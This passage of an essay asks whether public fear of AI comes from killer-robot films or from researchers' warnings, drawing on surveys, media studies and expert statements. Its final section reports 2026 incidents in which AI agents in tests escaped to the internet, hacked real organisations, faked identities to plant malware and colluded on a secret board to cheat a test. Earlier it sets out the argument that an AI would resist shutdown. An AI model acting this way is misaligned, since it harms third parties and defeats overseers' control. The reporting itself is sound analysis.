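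A British survey offers some evidence that people fear even the hopeful visions of AI. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel, described all eight themes to those who had heard of AI, and asked how each made them feel. Dominance is one of the hopes, but 34% were concerned about it and only 17% excited. This could just mean that people dislike the idea of smarter weapons. The result for gratification is stronger evidence. The survey described it in entirely positive terms, as a perfect friend who is always ready to listen, yet 30% were concerned and 11% excited.

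The survey's description of an uprising was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of those asked, 44% had heard this idea and 45% were concerned about it. But the description doesn't mention robots, violence or hostility, and Butler's kindly machines would fit it. These figures therefore don't separate people who fear a killer robot from those who fear losing control without violence.

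### Why films prefer an enemy with a body

The Royal Society's report, which came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, gives several reasons why imaginary AI so often looks human. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human form. Imaginary machines also tend to do jobs that people do. Finally, films need something to show on screen, and the cheapest way to put a machine in a drama is to have an actor play it, which gives it a face and human emotions.

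Robots in these stories are hostile for a similar reason. Stories need conflict, because a story in which nothing goes wrong is dull. But the conflict does not have to be with the robot. Astro Boy, the hero of a Japanese comic that ran from 1952 to 1968, is a friendly robot.

Film studios keep returning to the same plot for financial reasons. They approve new films based on the success of old ones, a system that Lana Wachowski, co-director of *The Matrix*, says "abhors originality". Newspaper editors in a hurry also need pictures that readers will recognise, and for British articles about AI safety they usually choose the Terminator.

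A hero also needs a chance of winning. The writers of the *Mission: Impossible* films chose a villain with no body, so they gave it a human henchman for Tom Cruise's character to fight. Such requirements lead people to give too much weight to scenarios that would make a good plot, a tendency the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "good story bias".

Most of what is silly about film robots comes from the needs of film-making, so it is not evidence of whether real AI is dangerous.

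### The film scenario and the researchers' scenario

People who warn of extinction describe a different scenario from the one in the usual film. The table compares the two and lists a story that comes closer to their scenario on each point.

| | Usual film | Researchers' scenario | A story that comes closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred of humans | Indifference to human interests | *Colossus* |
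| Body | Armed robots | Software | *Mission: Impossible* |
| Consciousness | The machine wakes up | None needed | *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war while playing a game |
| Pace | A war lasting years | Very fast, or too gradual to notice | Butler's letter, for the gradual version |
| Ending | Humans win | Humans probably lose | *Colossus* |

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reports that nearly every serious account of the danger rejects the idea of a malevolent AI. Eden, who ran a small London think tank on the subject, attributes the danger to indifference, as Hawking did in his anthill analogy. In the standard AI example, from Bostrom, programmers give a superintelligence the goal of making paperclips, and it turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. People and everything they need are made of material it can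 use, so it destroys them without any hostility.

An AI built to make paperclips might still behave much like Skynet. It can't make paperclips once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet launches its missiles because its operators panic and try to shut it down, so the film is closer to the researchers' argument than its reputation suggests.

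The line between indifference and malice has also become less clear since Eden wrote. Eden thought people could safely ignore the possibility that AI would develop human traits on its own, but language models learn from human writing, including stories about rogue AI. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stone that models do unethical things in experiments partly because they role-play the characters in these stories. She then asked what difference it would make to us whether the model felt threatened or was only acting the part. If she is right, killer-robot stories may influence how some machines behave as well as frighten the public.

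Software can do a lot of harm without a body, by sending messages, breaking into other computers and persuading people to do things. Yoshua Bengio's example in Stone's article is an AI trained in virology. A terrorist could use it to create a pandemic, or in theory the AI could come up with the weapon on its own. A lecturer who shows a video of robots falling over has therefore said little about the danger.

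In the films, the trouble often starts when a machine becomes conscious. Stone found that experts overwhelmingly agree that today's chatbots are not sentient. The researchers' argument applies even without sentience, because it is about whether a system can pursue a goal effectively and whether that goal is the right one. A chess program, for example, wins games without being aware that it has an opponent.

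Researchers disagree about how quickly the change to superintelligence would happen. Eden found that some theories have it taking a few hours and others decades. People have no time to organise a resistance in the fast version, while in the slow one they hand over one decision after another, as Butler imagined, with no obvious point at which to start resisting.

The film *Colossus* is unusual because the machine wins. That ending follows from the definition of superintelligence, since an AI that far exceeds the best humans at planning would be unlikely to start a fight it could lose or leave a weakness for the hero to find. Most of humanity survives, but the film still depicts an existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

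Some of these resemblances are not accidental. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. In a passage quoted in Floridi's *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*.

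### Why refuting the film is not enough

Eden complains that critics of the warnings often attack the plots of films, and sometimes attribute those plots to writers who have explicitly rejected them. The films and the warnings are easy to confuse because AI threatens all of humanity in both. But the paperclip example doesn't depend on a machine becoming conscious and hating us, so proving that this will never happen doesn't weaken it.

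In Stone's article, the linguist Emily Bender says she is not worried about algorithms bursting into consciousness and deciding to kill us all. That is a good reply to the film, but Bengio can agree with it and still worry. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, also in the article, disputes the researchers' scenario. He thinks that people who expect AI to pursue its goals at any cost are unconsciously describing Silicon Valley start-ups, whose founders compete that way, and he sees no reason to expect the same of a machine.

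Chiang's objection would need an answer even without films about robots. It doesn't settle the matter, since a bad analogy can lead people to a true prediction, and the paperclip argument is meant to derive the behaviour from the goal alone. But the objection is a claim about how AI systems will behave, so evidence from real systems can count for or against it.

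## What films and pictures of robots do to people's beliefs

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes him and answers that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers understand, usually for the worse. Researchers can't test Scharre's question directly, but they have counted the people who learn about AI from fiction, compared heavy viewers with light ones, and run experiments in which only some participants see or read about a robot. Most of the effects they found are small, and some stories made people more comfortable with robots.

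### How a story could change a belief

Films may influence people's beliefs because they are easy to remember. In *Robots in the Danger Zone*, Robb, Ahmad and colleagues (2020) describe the "cognitive miser" theory, which holds that people form opinions from incomplete information using shortcuts, mostly from the mass media. Someone who has never thought much about AI may picture a menacing film robot when a pollster mentions AI, and think the danger is real because it is easy to picture. If so, reminding people of these films just before asking them about AI should make them more worried.

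Cultivation is a slower process. Communication researchers developed cultivation theory in the 1970s to explain how people who watch a lot of television come to expect the real world to resemble it. Someone who has seen forty films in which machines rebel might come to expect real machines to rebel. The theory predicts that heavy viewers will worry more than light viewers, whether or not they have just been reminded of what they watched.

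A film may also persuade people because they become absorbed in it, which psychologists call transportation, and stop arguing with it. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, reviews experiments in which people read a story and then used facts from it, including false ones, to answer questions about the real world. Readers relied less on facts from a fantastical story than on facts from an ordinary one, so a film about a time-travelling robot may be less persuasive than its popularity suggests.

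In these three accounts the film causes the worry, but the worry may have another cause, and fiction may supply only the words and pictures people use to express it. The political scientist Charli Carpenter suspects this is true of autonomous weapons. Hollywood has produced many kinds of armed robot, and not all of them rebel, so Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, asked why everyone used the image of an uprising, and guessed that people were already uneasy about machines that kill without human orders. The woman in Florida who mentioned Skynet might have been afraid of AI for some other reason and used the film to explain her fear. In that case, showing that Skynet is unrealistic would not have reassured her.

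### Who has seen the films, and who mentions them

Most people have had the chance to pick up the fear from a film. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a CBS News poll from 2016 in which only 19% had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Their own survey, which Google ran with the polling firm Ipsos in July 2019, covered 10,005 people in eight countries. Respondents said they had learned about AI from:

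- social media (45%)
- television reports and commentary (42%)
- films or TV shows (40%)
- magazine or online articles (32%)
- family and friends (31%)

Only 13% mentioned their own experience of products that use AI.

Fiction was about as common a source as television news. Some respondents had clearly taken a warning from it, including an American who asked whether nobody else watched films or read science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". But respondents who named films as a source weren't necessarily frightened by them. When asked what feelings AI brought to mind, some mentioned Skynet and the Terminator, and the researchers filed these answers under "futuristic", a category that included hopeful answers as well as fearful ones.

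Many people think of robots when they hear about AI. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 622 people explained how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter mentioned robots, while 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions. Only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. Two of them named *The Terminator* and six named *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him. More people, nearly 8%, expressed anxiety, often in a word or two such as "scary" or "creepy". The question asked people to describe AI, not to say where their fears came from, so 2% probably understates the influence of fiction. But if films were what people mainly thought of, more people should have mentioned them.

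The confusion between AI and robots also makes surveys of fear harder to interpret. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) discusses an American study that found heightened fear of "autonomous robots and artificial intelligence" in about a quarter of the population. The study's scale combined two questions about robots, one of them about robots taking jobs, with two about AI. Someone with a high score could have been picturing a Terminator, a factory robot or a program that turns down loans.

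Cave and colleagues also asked whether people had come across each of their eight themes in the media or in conversation. If stories caused the fears, people should be most concerned about the ideas they hear most often. The table shows the results for the four fears.

| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: machines replace the need for humans | 55% | 51% | 35% |
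| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation: people prefer AI to each other | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Alienation caused as much concern as obsolescence, although far fewer people had heard of it. Many respondents must have become concerned about the idea on first reading it in the survey, so people do not need years of films to find an idea about AI worrying. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because the description of obsolescence also mentioned relationships and socialising.)

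Familiarity may matter more for what people think will happen. The more widely known a fear was, the more likely people thought it was to come true, as expected if people judge likelihood by how easily an idea comes to mind. But this pattern rests on only four ideas, and the media may talk more about things that are likely.

### The phrase "killer robots"

Campaigners for a treaty banning autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to frighten the public. Carpenter and Kevin Young, another political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots", and asked people which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles that included several with killer robots. Half the sample saw the list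 before the questions about weapons, so they had just been reminded of films when they gave their opinion. The other half saw it afterwards.

Carpenter and Young explain in Good Authority that neither change made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the label did not change people's opinions. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and more strongly still if the list of films came first.

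Heavy viewing is correlated with opposition but may not cause it, since people who like science fiction may also think more about technology and war. The effect of the list on heavy viewers is better evidence that films can influence people who know them well, because the researchers decided who saw the list first. But this effect appeared in only a small part of the sample, so it is more likely to be a fluke than an effect seen across the whole sample.

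Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and members of the military, who have better sources than films for how weapons go wrong.

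The experiment leaves a good deal open, because a list of film titles is a much weaker stimulus than a two-hour film. Opposing autonomous weapons is also different from believing that AI will end humanity, since someone can want them banned because they might shoot the wrong person.

### Stories that make robots less frightening

In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked 379 older adults, whose average age was 66, to list up to three films with a robot in them. Those who listed more films were less anxious about robots, which is the opposite of what we would expect if robot films frighten people. People also had more positive attitudes if the robots they remembered looked human or aroused sympathy.

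This was a survey, so the films may not have caused the calm. People who are relaxed about robots may watch more robot films or remember them better. The study also could not compare people who remembered robot films with people who remembered none, because all 379 participants remembered at least one. According to Penn State, where the researchers worked, 160 remembered one film, 129 two and 90 three.

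In an experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), 75 people met Telenoid, a humanlike robot, after reading a short story about it, a factual leaflet or nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), those who read the story found the robot more appealing and less eerie than the other two groups. This is some evidence against the education argument, because the leaflet was a small piece of education and it reassured people less than the story did. But the study had only about 25 people per group, and finding one robot eerie is very different from believing that AI will cause human extinction.

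Appel and colleagues later tested a whole film, randomly assigning 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his robot carer, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science fiction film of similar length with no robots. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what a robot carer could do, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later.

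But the film had no detectable effect on willingness to use such a robot. The differences, 0.16 points straight afterwards and 0.12 two weeks later, could easily be due to chance. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a real difference of half a point.

Appel and colleagues argue that the film worked indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robot felt it fitted better with their lives and principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The experiment randomised only the film, so the later steps are correlations. Students who already liked the thought of a robot carer may have scored higher on both measures. The researchers also accept that a film that showed the technology as a dangerous product of human arrogance might have had a more negative effect.

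Together these studies suggest that a film can shape how people picture a technology without changing whether they want it. They also suggest that science fiction is too varied to have a single effect on attitudes. Young and Carpenter asked about weapons, while Sundar and colleagues asked about machines that might help around the house, and science fiction viewers have seen both. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues studied how support for AI changed in a representative panel of Americans. Use of technology news predicted the change, while science fiction viewing was related to it only under certain conditions.

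### Robots at the top of news articles

People who never watch science fiction may still see its robots in the news. Better Images of AI, a nonprofit, campaigns against the humanoid robots and cyborgs that appear in searches for pictures of AI, arguing that they give people unrealistic expectations. Other critics say that such pictures hide the responsibility of the people who build AI and may feed fears of an apocalypse. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, reviews these complaints. One critic it cites objects that articles about language models come with photographs of robots, though nobody would illustrate an article about apples with a pear.

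The researchers then checked how common the robots were in six German newspapers and magazines, using 818 images from 589 articles about AI published in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT appeared. People rather than robots dominated the pictures, and the pictures mostly suited the articles. But all six were serious publications, as the researchers left out tabloids after finding few illustrated articles about AI in them.

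Other studies they cite have mixed results. One covered news articles collected by the website AI Topics and found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Another found that people appeared in 72% of the pictures the *New York Times* ran with stories about AI, and in 85% of *China Daily*'s. When those pictures showed the AI itself, though, it was usually a humanoid robot. The complaint is therefore fair for some of the press but not all of it.

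The best test of whether such pictures matter comes from Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they divided a representative sample of 1,936 American adults at random in two ways. For the pictures, there were four groups:

- no picture
- an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri
- two friendly-looking household robots
- a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the murderous robot from an *Avengers* film

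Participants also read either a sentence about AI improving lives, a sentence saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences, or neither. Then they said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 2 was neutral and higher scores meant more support for AI.

The pictures alone had no significant effect. With around 500 people in each picture group, the experiment would probably have detected an average difference of a fifth of a point. The sentences had a small effect. People who read only the hopeful one averaged 2.59, and people who read only the frightening one averaged 2.41. A random person from the first group would be more supportive than a random person from the second about 55% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who had read no sentence.

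Pictures did affect support when combined with words. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film robots and read that AI could end humanity. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the Siri logo and the speaker and read the hopeful sentence. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to conclude from a picture until they read a sentence with a similar message. Even this effect was small, explaining about 1% of the variation in people's answers, and the least supportive group was still slightly on the supportive side of neutral.

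This experiment has two main weaknesses as a test of the second premise. It measured support for AI rather than fear of extinction, and someone can support AI research while thinking it dangerous. It also gave everyone, including those who saw no picture, a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves". Rethink Priorities suspected this phrase of making people imagine something hostile, so the film robots may have had less additional effect.

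A minor survey result also counts against the idea that pictures strongly influence beliefs. British tabloids often print pictures of the Terminator, so Cave and colleagues were surprised that people of lower social status were less likely than those of higher status to have heard that computers might become more powerful than us (39% compared with 47%).

None of these experiments showed people a film about hostile AI and then asked them about human extinction. Two used written articles instead. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people rated positive and negative news articles about factory robots very differently, but that shows only that they noticed the slant. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used "doomsday" articles about severe risks to check whether a single reading session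 can change people's views at all. It would not be hard to run the most direct test of the premise, which would show *The Terminator* to one group and a different thriller to the other.

### Whether Japan's friendly robots explain anything

In a 2007 study of nearly 500 people, Americans were the most positive about robots, while Japanese and Mexican participants were more negative. This is evidence against the popular account that Westerners fear robots because they grew up with the Terminator, while the Japanese like them because they grew up with Astro Boy and Doraemon. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) repeats that account but immediately cites the study against it.

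Other studies support the popular view. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which Westerners tended to see robots as a threat to what makes humans special and the Japanese did not. In another, people in Japan and South Korea were more willing than people in Spain to buy a robot tutor. Cave and colleagues note that the Japanese and South Koreans are much more positive about having an AI as a friend. The results seem to depend on the type of robot and on which Western country researchers compare with Japan.

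Attitudes to weapons may be different. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) found that survey respondents in France, India, Japan and the United States generally took a rather negative view of AI weapons and mostly wanted them regulated.

Even if the Japanese clearly did like robots more, that wouldn't show that comics were the reason. Liking robots could instead lead people to buy comics about nice ones. Countries also differ in many other ways. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 14% of South Koreans gave worried answers about AI, compared with 30% of Americans. The researchers link South Korea's distinctive answers to its familiarity with the technology, as it has more robots relative to its size than any other country.

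News coverage also differs between countries. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of 57 Chinese and American newspaper articles about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese articles more often portrayed AlphaGo as unthreatening.

### Old films and a new fear

The growth of the fear is especially hard to attribute to fiction. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who name AI unprompted has risen sharply since December 2022, 38 years after *The Terminator* came out. The last two *Mission: Impossible* films were released during this period, but the steepest increase came after December 2025, more than six months after the second film.

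For decades, people had known the image of the killer robot and still felt fairly positive about robots. Javaheri and colleagues analysed about 17,000 news items about robots from 2011 to 2018 and sorted them by tone into groups, all of which were neutral or positive. Of nearly 38,000 tweets, mostly from 2018, only about a tenth fell into a negative group.

News coverage, unlike the films, changed at about the same time as public opinion. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that articles focused more on risk after ChatGPT's release, and that more of them referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining them. Brauner and colleagues describe a separate study of newspaper headlines, which found that coverage of AI increased after the release and became more negative in tone. A change in coverage could explain a change in opinion, while films that stayed the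 same could not do so alone. But this doesn't prove that the news caused the fear, because both may have been responses to the same events.

Films could still have contributed by affecting how people reacted to the news. Someone who reads about unspecified "AI dangers" has to imagine what they might be, and can draw on a familiar film. The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues fits this idea, because the film robots had an effect only in combination with words. If the idea is right, fear should have risen most since 2022 among people who had seen many such films. Brewer and colleagues collected their panel data before ChatGPT appeared, so the data can't show whether it did.

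The second premise goes well beyond the evidence. Many people learn about AI from fiction, and a film can give them a clearer picture of a robot, but no experiment described here shows that fiction makes people believe AI will end humanity. Films may still have that effect, since the experiments were short and a lifetime of viewing may do more than a single picture. But anyone who claims that the fear comes mainly from films has to explain why it grew so much when the films had hardly changed.

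## Warnings from researchers, companies and real incidents

Since the first computers, scientists have warned that machines might take control. The warnings became much more common in 2023, when the heads of AI companies joined in. In the summer of 2026, two of those companies admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. These warnings and incidents, which people learned about from the news, fit the recent growth of the fear better than films do. But so much happened at once that nobody can say how much each event contributed.

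### Warnings before ChatGPT

In a 1951 lecture, Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. On BBC radio the same year, he said that even if we could keep the machines under control by turning off the power "at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), worried more about giving a machine the wrong goal. In *Science* in 1960, he pointed out that a machine may act too fast for anyone to step in, so we should be sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire". One of his examples was a program that had learned to play draughts better than Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it. Samuel replied in the same journal that "a machine is not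 a genie" and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. This doesn't answer Wiener, who was worried about what people would put in. Hawking's anonymous teacher gave students much the same reassurance as Samuel 55 years later.

I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, when he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

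Few people outside universities noticed these warnings until 2014. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a long philosophical book that became a bestseller. Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December the BBC asked Hawking about his new speech software, which learned from his writing and suggested his next word. He was pleased with it, but said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Three months later Popular Science quoted Musk and Hawking but dismissed them as clever outsiders who did not necessarily understand AI research and had taken their assumptions from science fiction.

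The warnings share a core argument. People dominate other animals because we are better at planning, inventing and working together, and no known law of nature stops a machine from becoming better than us at all three. Such a machine would pursue whatever goal its training gave it, and nobody knows how to ensure that this is the goal we want. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, as with the paperclip-maker. If its goal conflicted with ours, it would probably win. Turing and Good wrote mainly about machines overtaking us, and Wiener about machines with the wrong goal. Bostrom combined these ideas and argued at length that the machine would resist interference.

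### Public statements since 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. In May, Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

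At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most famous prize, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. The Center kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign. It gives no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy, so the signatures show that many experts took the danger seriously, but not that they agreed on any of those points.

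The warnings of 2025 called for stronger action. In September, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI through training instead of designing it part by part, so it can end up with aims that nobody chose and nobody can detect. In their view, a superintelligence with such aims would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In October, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, but tens of thousands of people did, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist.

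On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

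Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it. The news that month could have made anyone who followed it afraid of AI, even if they had never seen a film about it.

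### Why Yoshua Bengio changed his mind

In 2015 Bengio thought the fear of AI was a bigger problem than AI itself. His work on neural networks helped make today's systems possible, and he expected machines to need decades or even centuries to match human intelligence. If so, there was plenty of time to solve any problem of controlling them, and frightening the public would do harm for no benefit.

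ChatGPT changed his estimate because it handled language far better than he had expected any machine to at that stage. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI might be only a few years or a couple of decades away. By then he had signed the March letter and the May statement, and had told the BBC he felt "lost" over his life's work. He has since said he should have seen the danger much earlier, and that thinking about the future of his children and grandson made it impossible to go on as before.

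Bengio remained uncertain whether AI would lead to disaster. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that "nobody has a crystal ball" and that AI researchers disagree about which scenarios to expect. He said some scenarios were fantastically good, others were terrible, and people talked about human extinction. He wanted governments to invest in research that would help everyone "see through this fog better". He also said there were arguments from computer science for how each catastrophe could happen. One catastrophe he listed was "creating monsters that could turn against humans". That is roughly the plot of *Frankenstein*, so even a researcher with technical reasons for his worry may describe it in the language of fiction.

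Since then Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI without goals of its own.

He withdrew his reassurance mainly because he no longer believed that dangerous AI was far off. His old worry about attacks on researchers is still reasonable, because they could happen whether or not the warnings are true.

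His reversal carries some weight because it went against his interests, since he had to conclude that his life's work might be dangerous. But LeCun had similar expertise, saw the same systems and did not change his mind. Members of the public can't tell who is right from the number of famous scientists on each side.

### How the news carries the warnings

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) is the longest study of press coverage. From the more than three million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, Fast and Horvitz picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was and marked any hopes or fears it expressed.

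The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Coverage of AI also grew sharply after 2009, so the number of these articles must have risen even faster than their share. Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years.

The figures for loss of control are rough because the archive contained only 231 mentions over three decades, and Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it.

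Fast and Horvitz also used Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples when defining loss of control, so their count does not separate articles about films from articles about scientists. Other details suggest that scientists were behind much of the increase. The newspaper's association of AI with science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s and then weakened, while mentions of losing control became more common. The 2009 article they quote as an example is about computer scientists debating whether to limit their own research, a debate Horvitz had helped to organise.

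Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman looked for the source of the fear more directly, using Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that people who associated AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this association became popular from the last quarter of 2014, when Hawking gave his BBC interview. No AI system had caused a disaster, and Neri and Cozman concluded that experts' public statements had created the perception of risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that experts can make people more aware of a danger that has not caused any incidents.

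Twitter users are not typical of the public, and someone who repeats Hawking's warning may already have been uneasy. Even so, this evidence is a serious problem for the second premise of the education argument, because Hawking's remark was new and *The Terminator* was thirty years old.

Newer studies of the press cover shorter periods. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), who found that headlines grew more negative after ChatGPT's launch, also found that the coverage often presented AI as independent, mysterious and beyond human control, according to Brauner and colleagues. An analysis of the technology magazine *WIRED* instead found that positive and negative language both grew stronger. Neither result shows how readers reacted.

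News coverage also gives a selective picture of what experts think, because researchers who resign in alarm make headlines around the world, while those who stay because the work seems safe do not.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Neri and Cozman wrote before there had been any notable incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. Anthropic then reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more cases, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). In each case an AI agent taking part in a security exercise reached the open internet and broke into a real organisation, which did not notice.

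Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests, the instructions wrongly told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The older models carried on even after finding evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic said it had seen no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own".

On 5 August, OpenAI and the British government's AI safety institute both revealed further cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that one agent had faked identities to plant malicious software and another had broken into a real website.

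These agents were closer to Wiener's warning than to the robots in the films. They carried out an assigned task in a way that nobody wanted, without hating anyone or planning an uprising, and in several cases people found out only later.

Journalists often described the incidents in the language of prison breaks. One example is the Washington Post headline *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), on an article about a group of OpenAI's models that set up a secret message board to help each other cheat in a test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026), in *Scientific American*, had a headline saying that agents "went 'rogue' again". ABC's headline described the models as hacking "on their own". ABC's wording is true in the sense that nobody told the models to attack those organisations,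 but someone who read only the headline could easily think that the models had also set their own goal.

The press is only partly to blame for this, because Anthropic itself wrote that its models had "broken out". The events were also alarming when described plainly, because companies that employ some of the world's leading AI experts had lost track of what their own systems were doing.

Both companies paused some of their tests while they improved the monitoring. In September the United Nations' human rights chief asked for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Another senator, Chris Van Hollen, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*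 (2026) describes a poll in which 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for slower development, and 73% thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

### Whether the timing fits

If warnings or incidents caused the fear, it should have grown after them. The best long series on concern about AI, Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), records how many American adults feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.

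| Survey | Prominent warnings since the previous survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | First survey in the series | 37% |
| 2022 | None comparable to the later ones | 38% |
| 2023 | Pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, extinction statement | 52% |
| 2024 | Resignations of safety researchers from OpenAI | 51% |
| 2025 | First International AI Safety Report | 50% |
| June 2026 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, superintelligence statement | 52% |

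Nearly all the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the warnings of spring 2023 could have caused it, but the agent incidents three years later could not. The warnings of 2025 made no visible difference, but the question is about daily life, and someone newly worried about extinction might answer as before. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of people who named AI unprompted kept rising through 2024 and 2025. It had risen again by August 2026, after the first disclosures, but some of that rise may have come before them, because the previous survey was in December.

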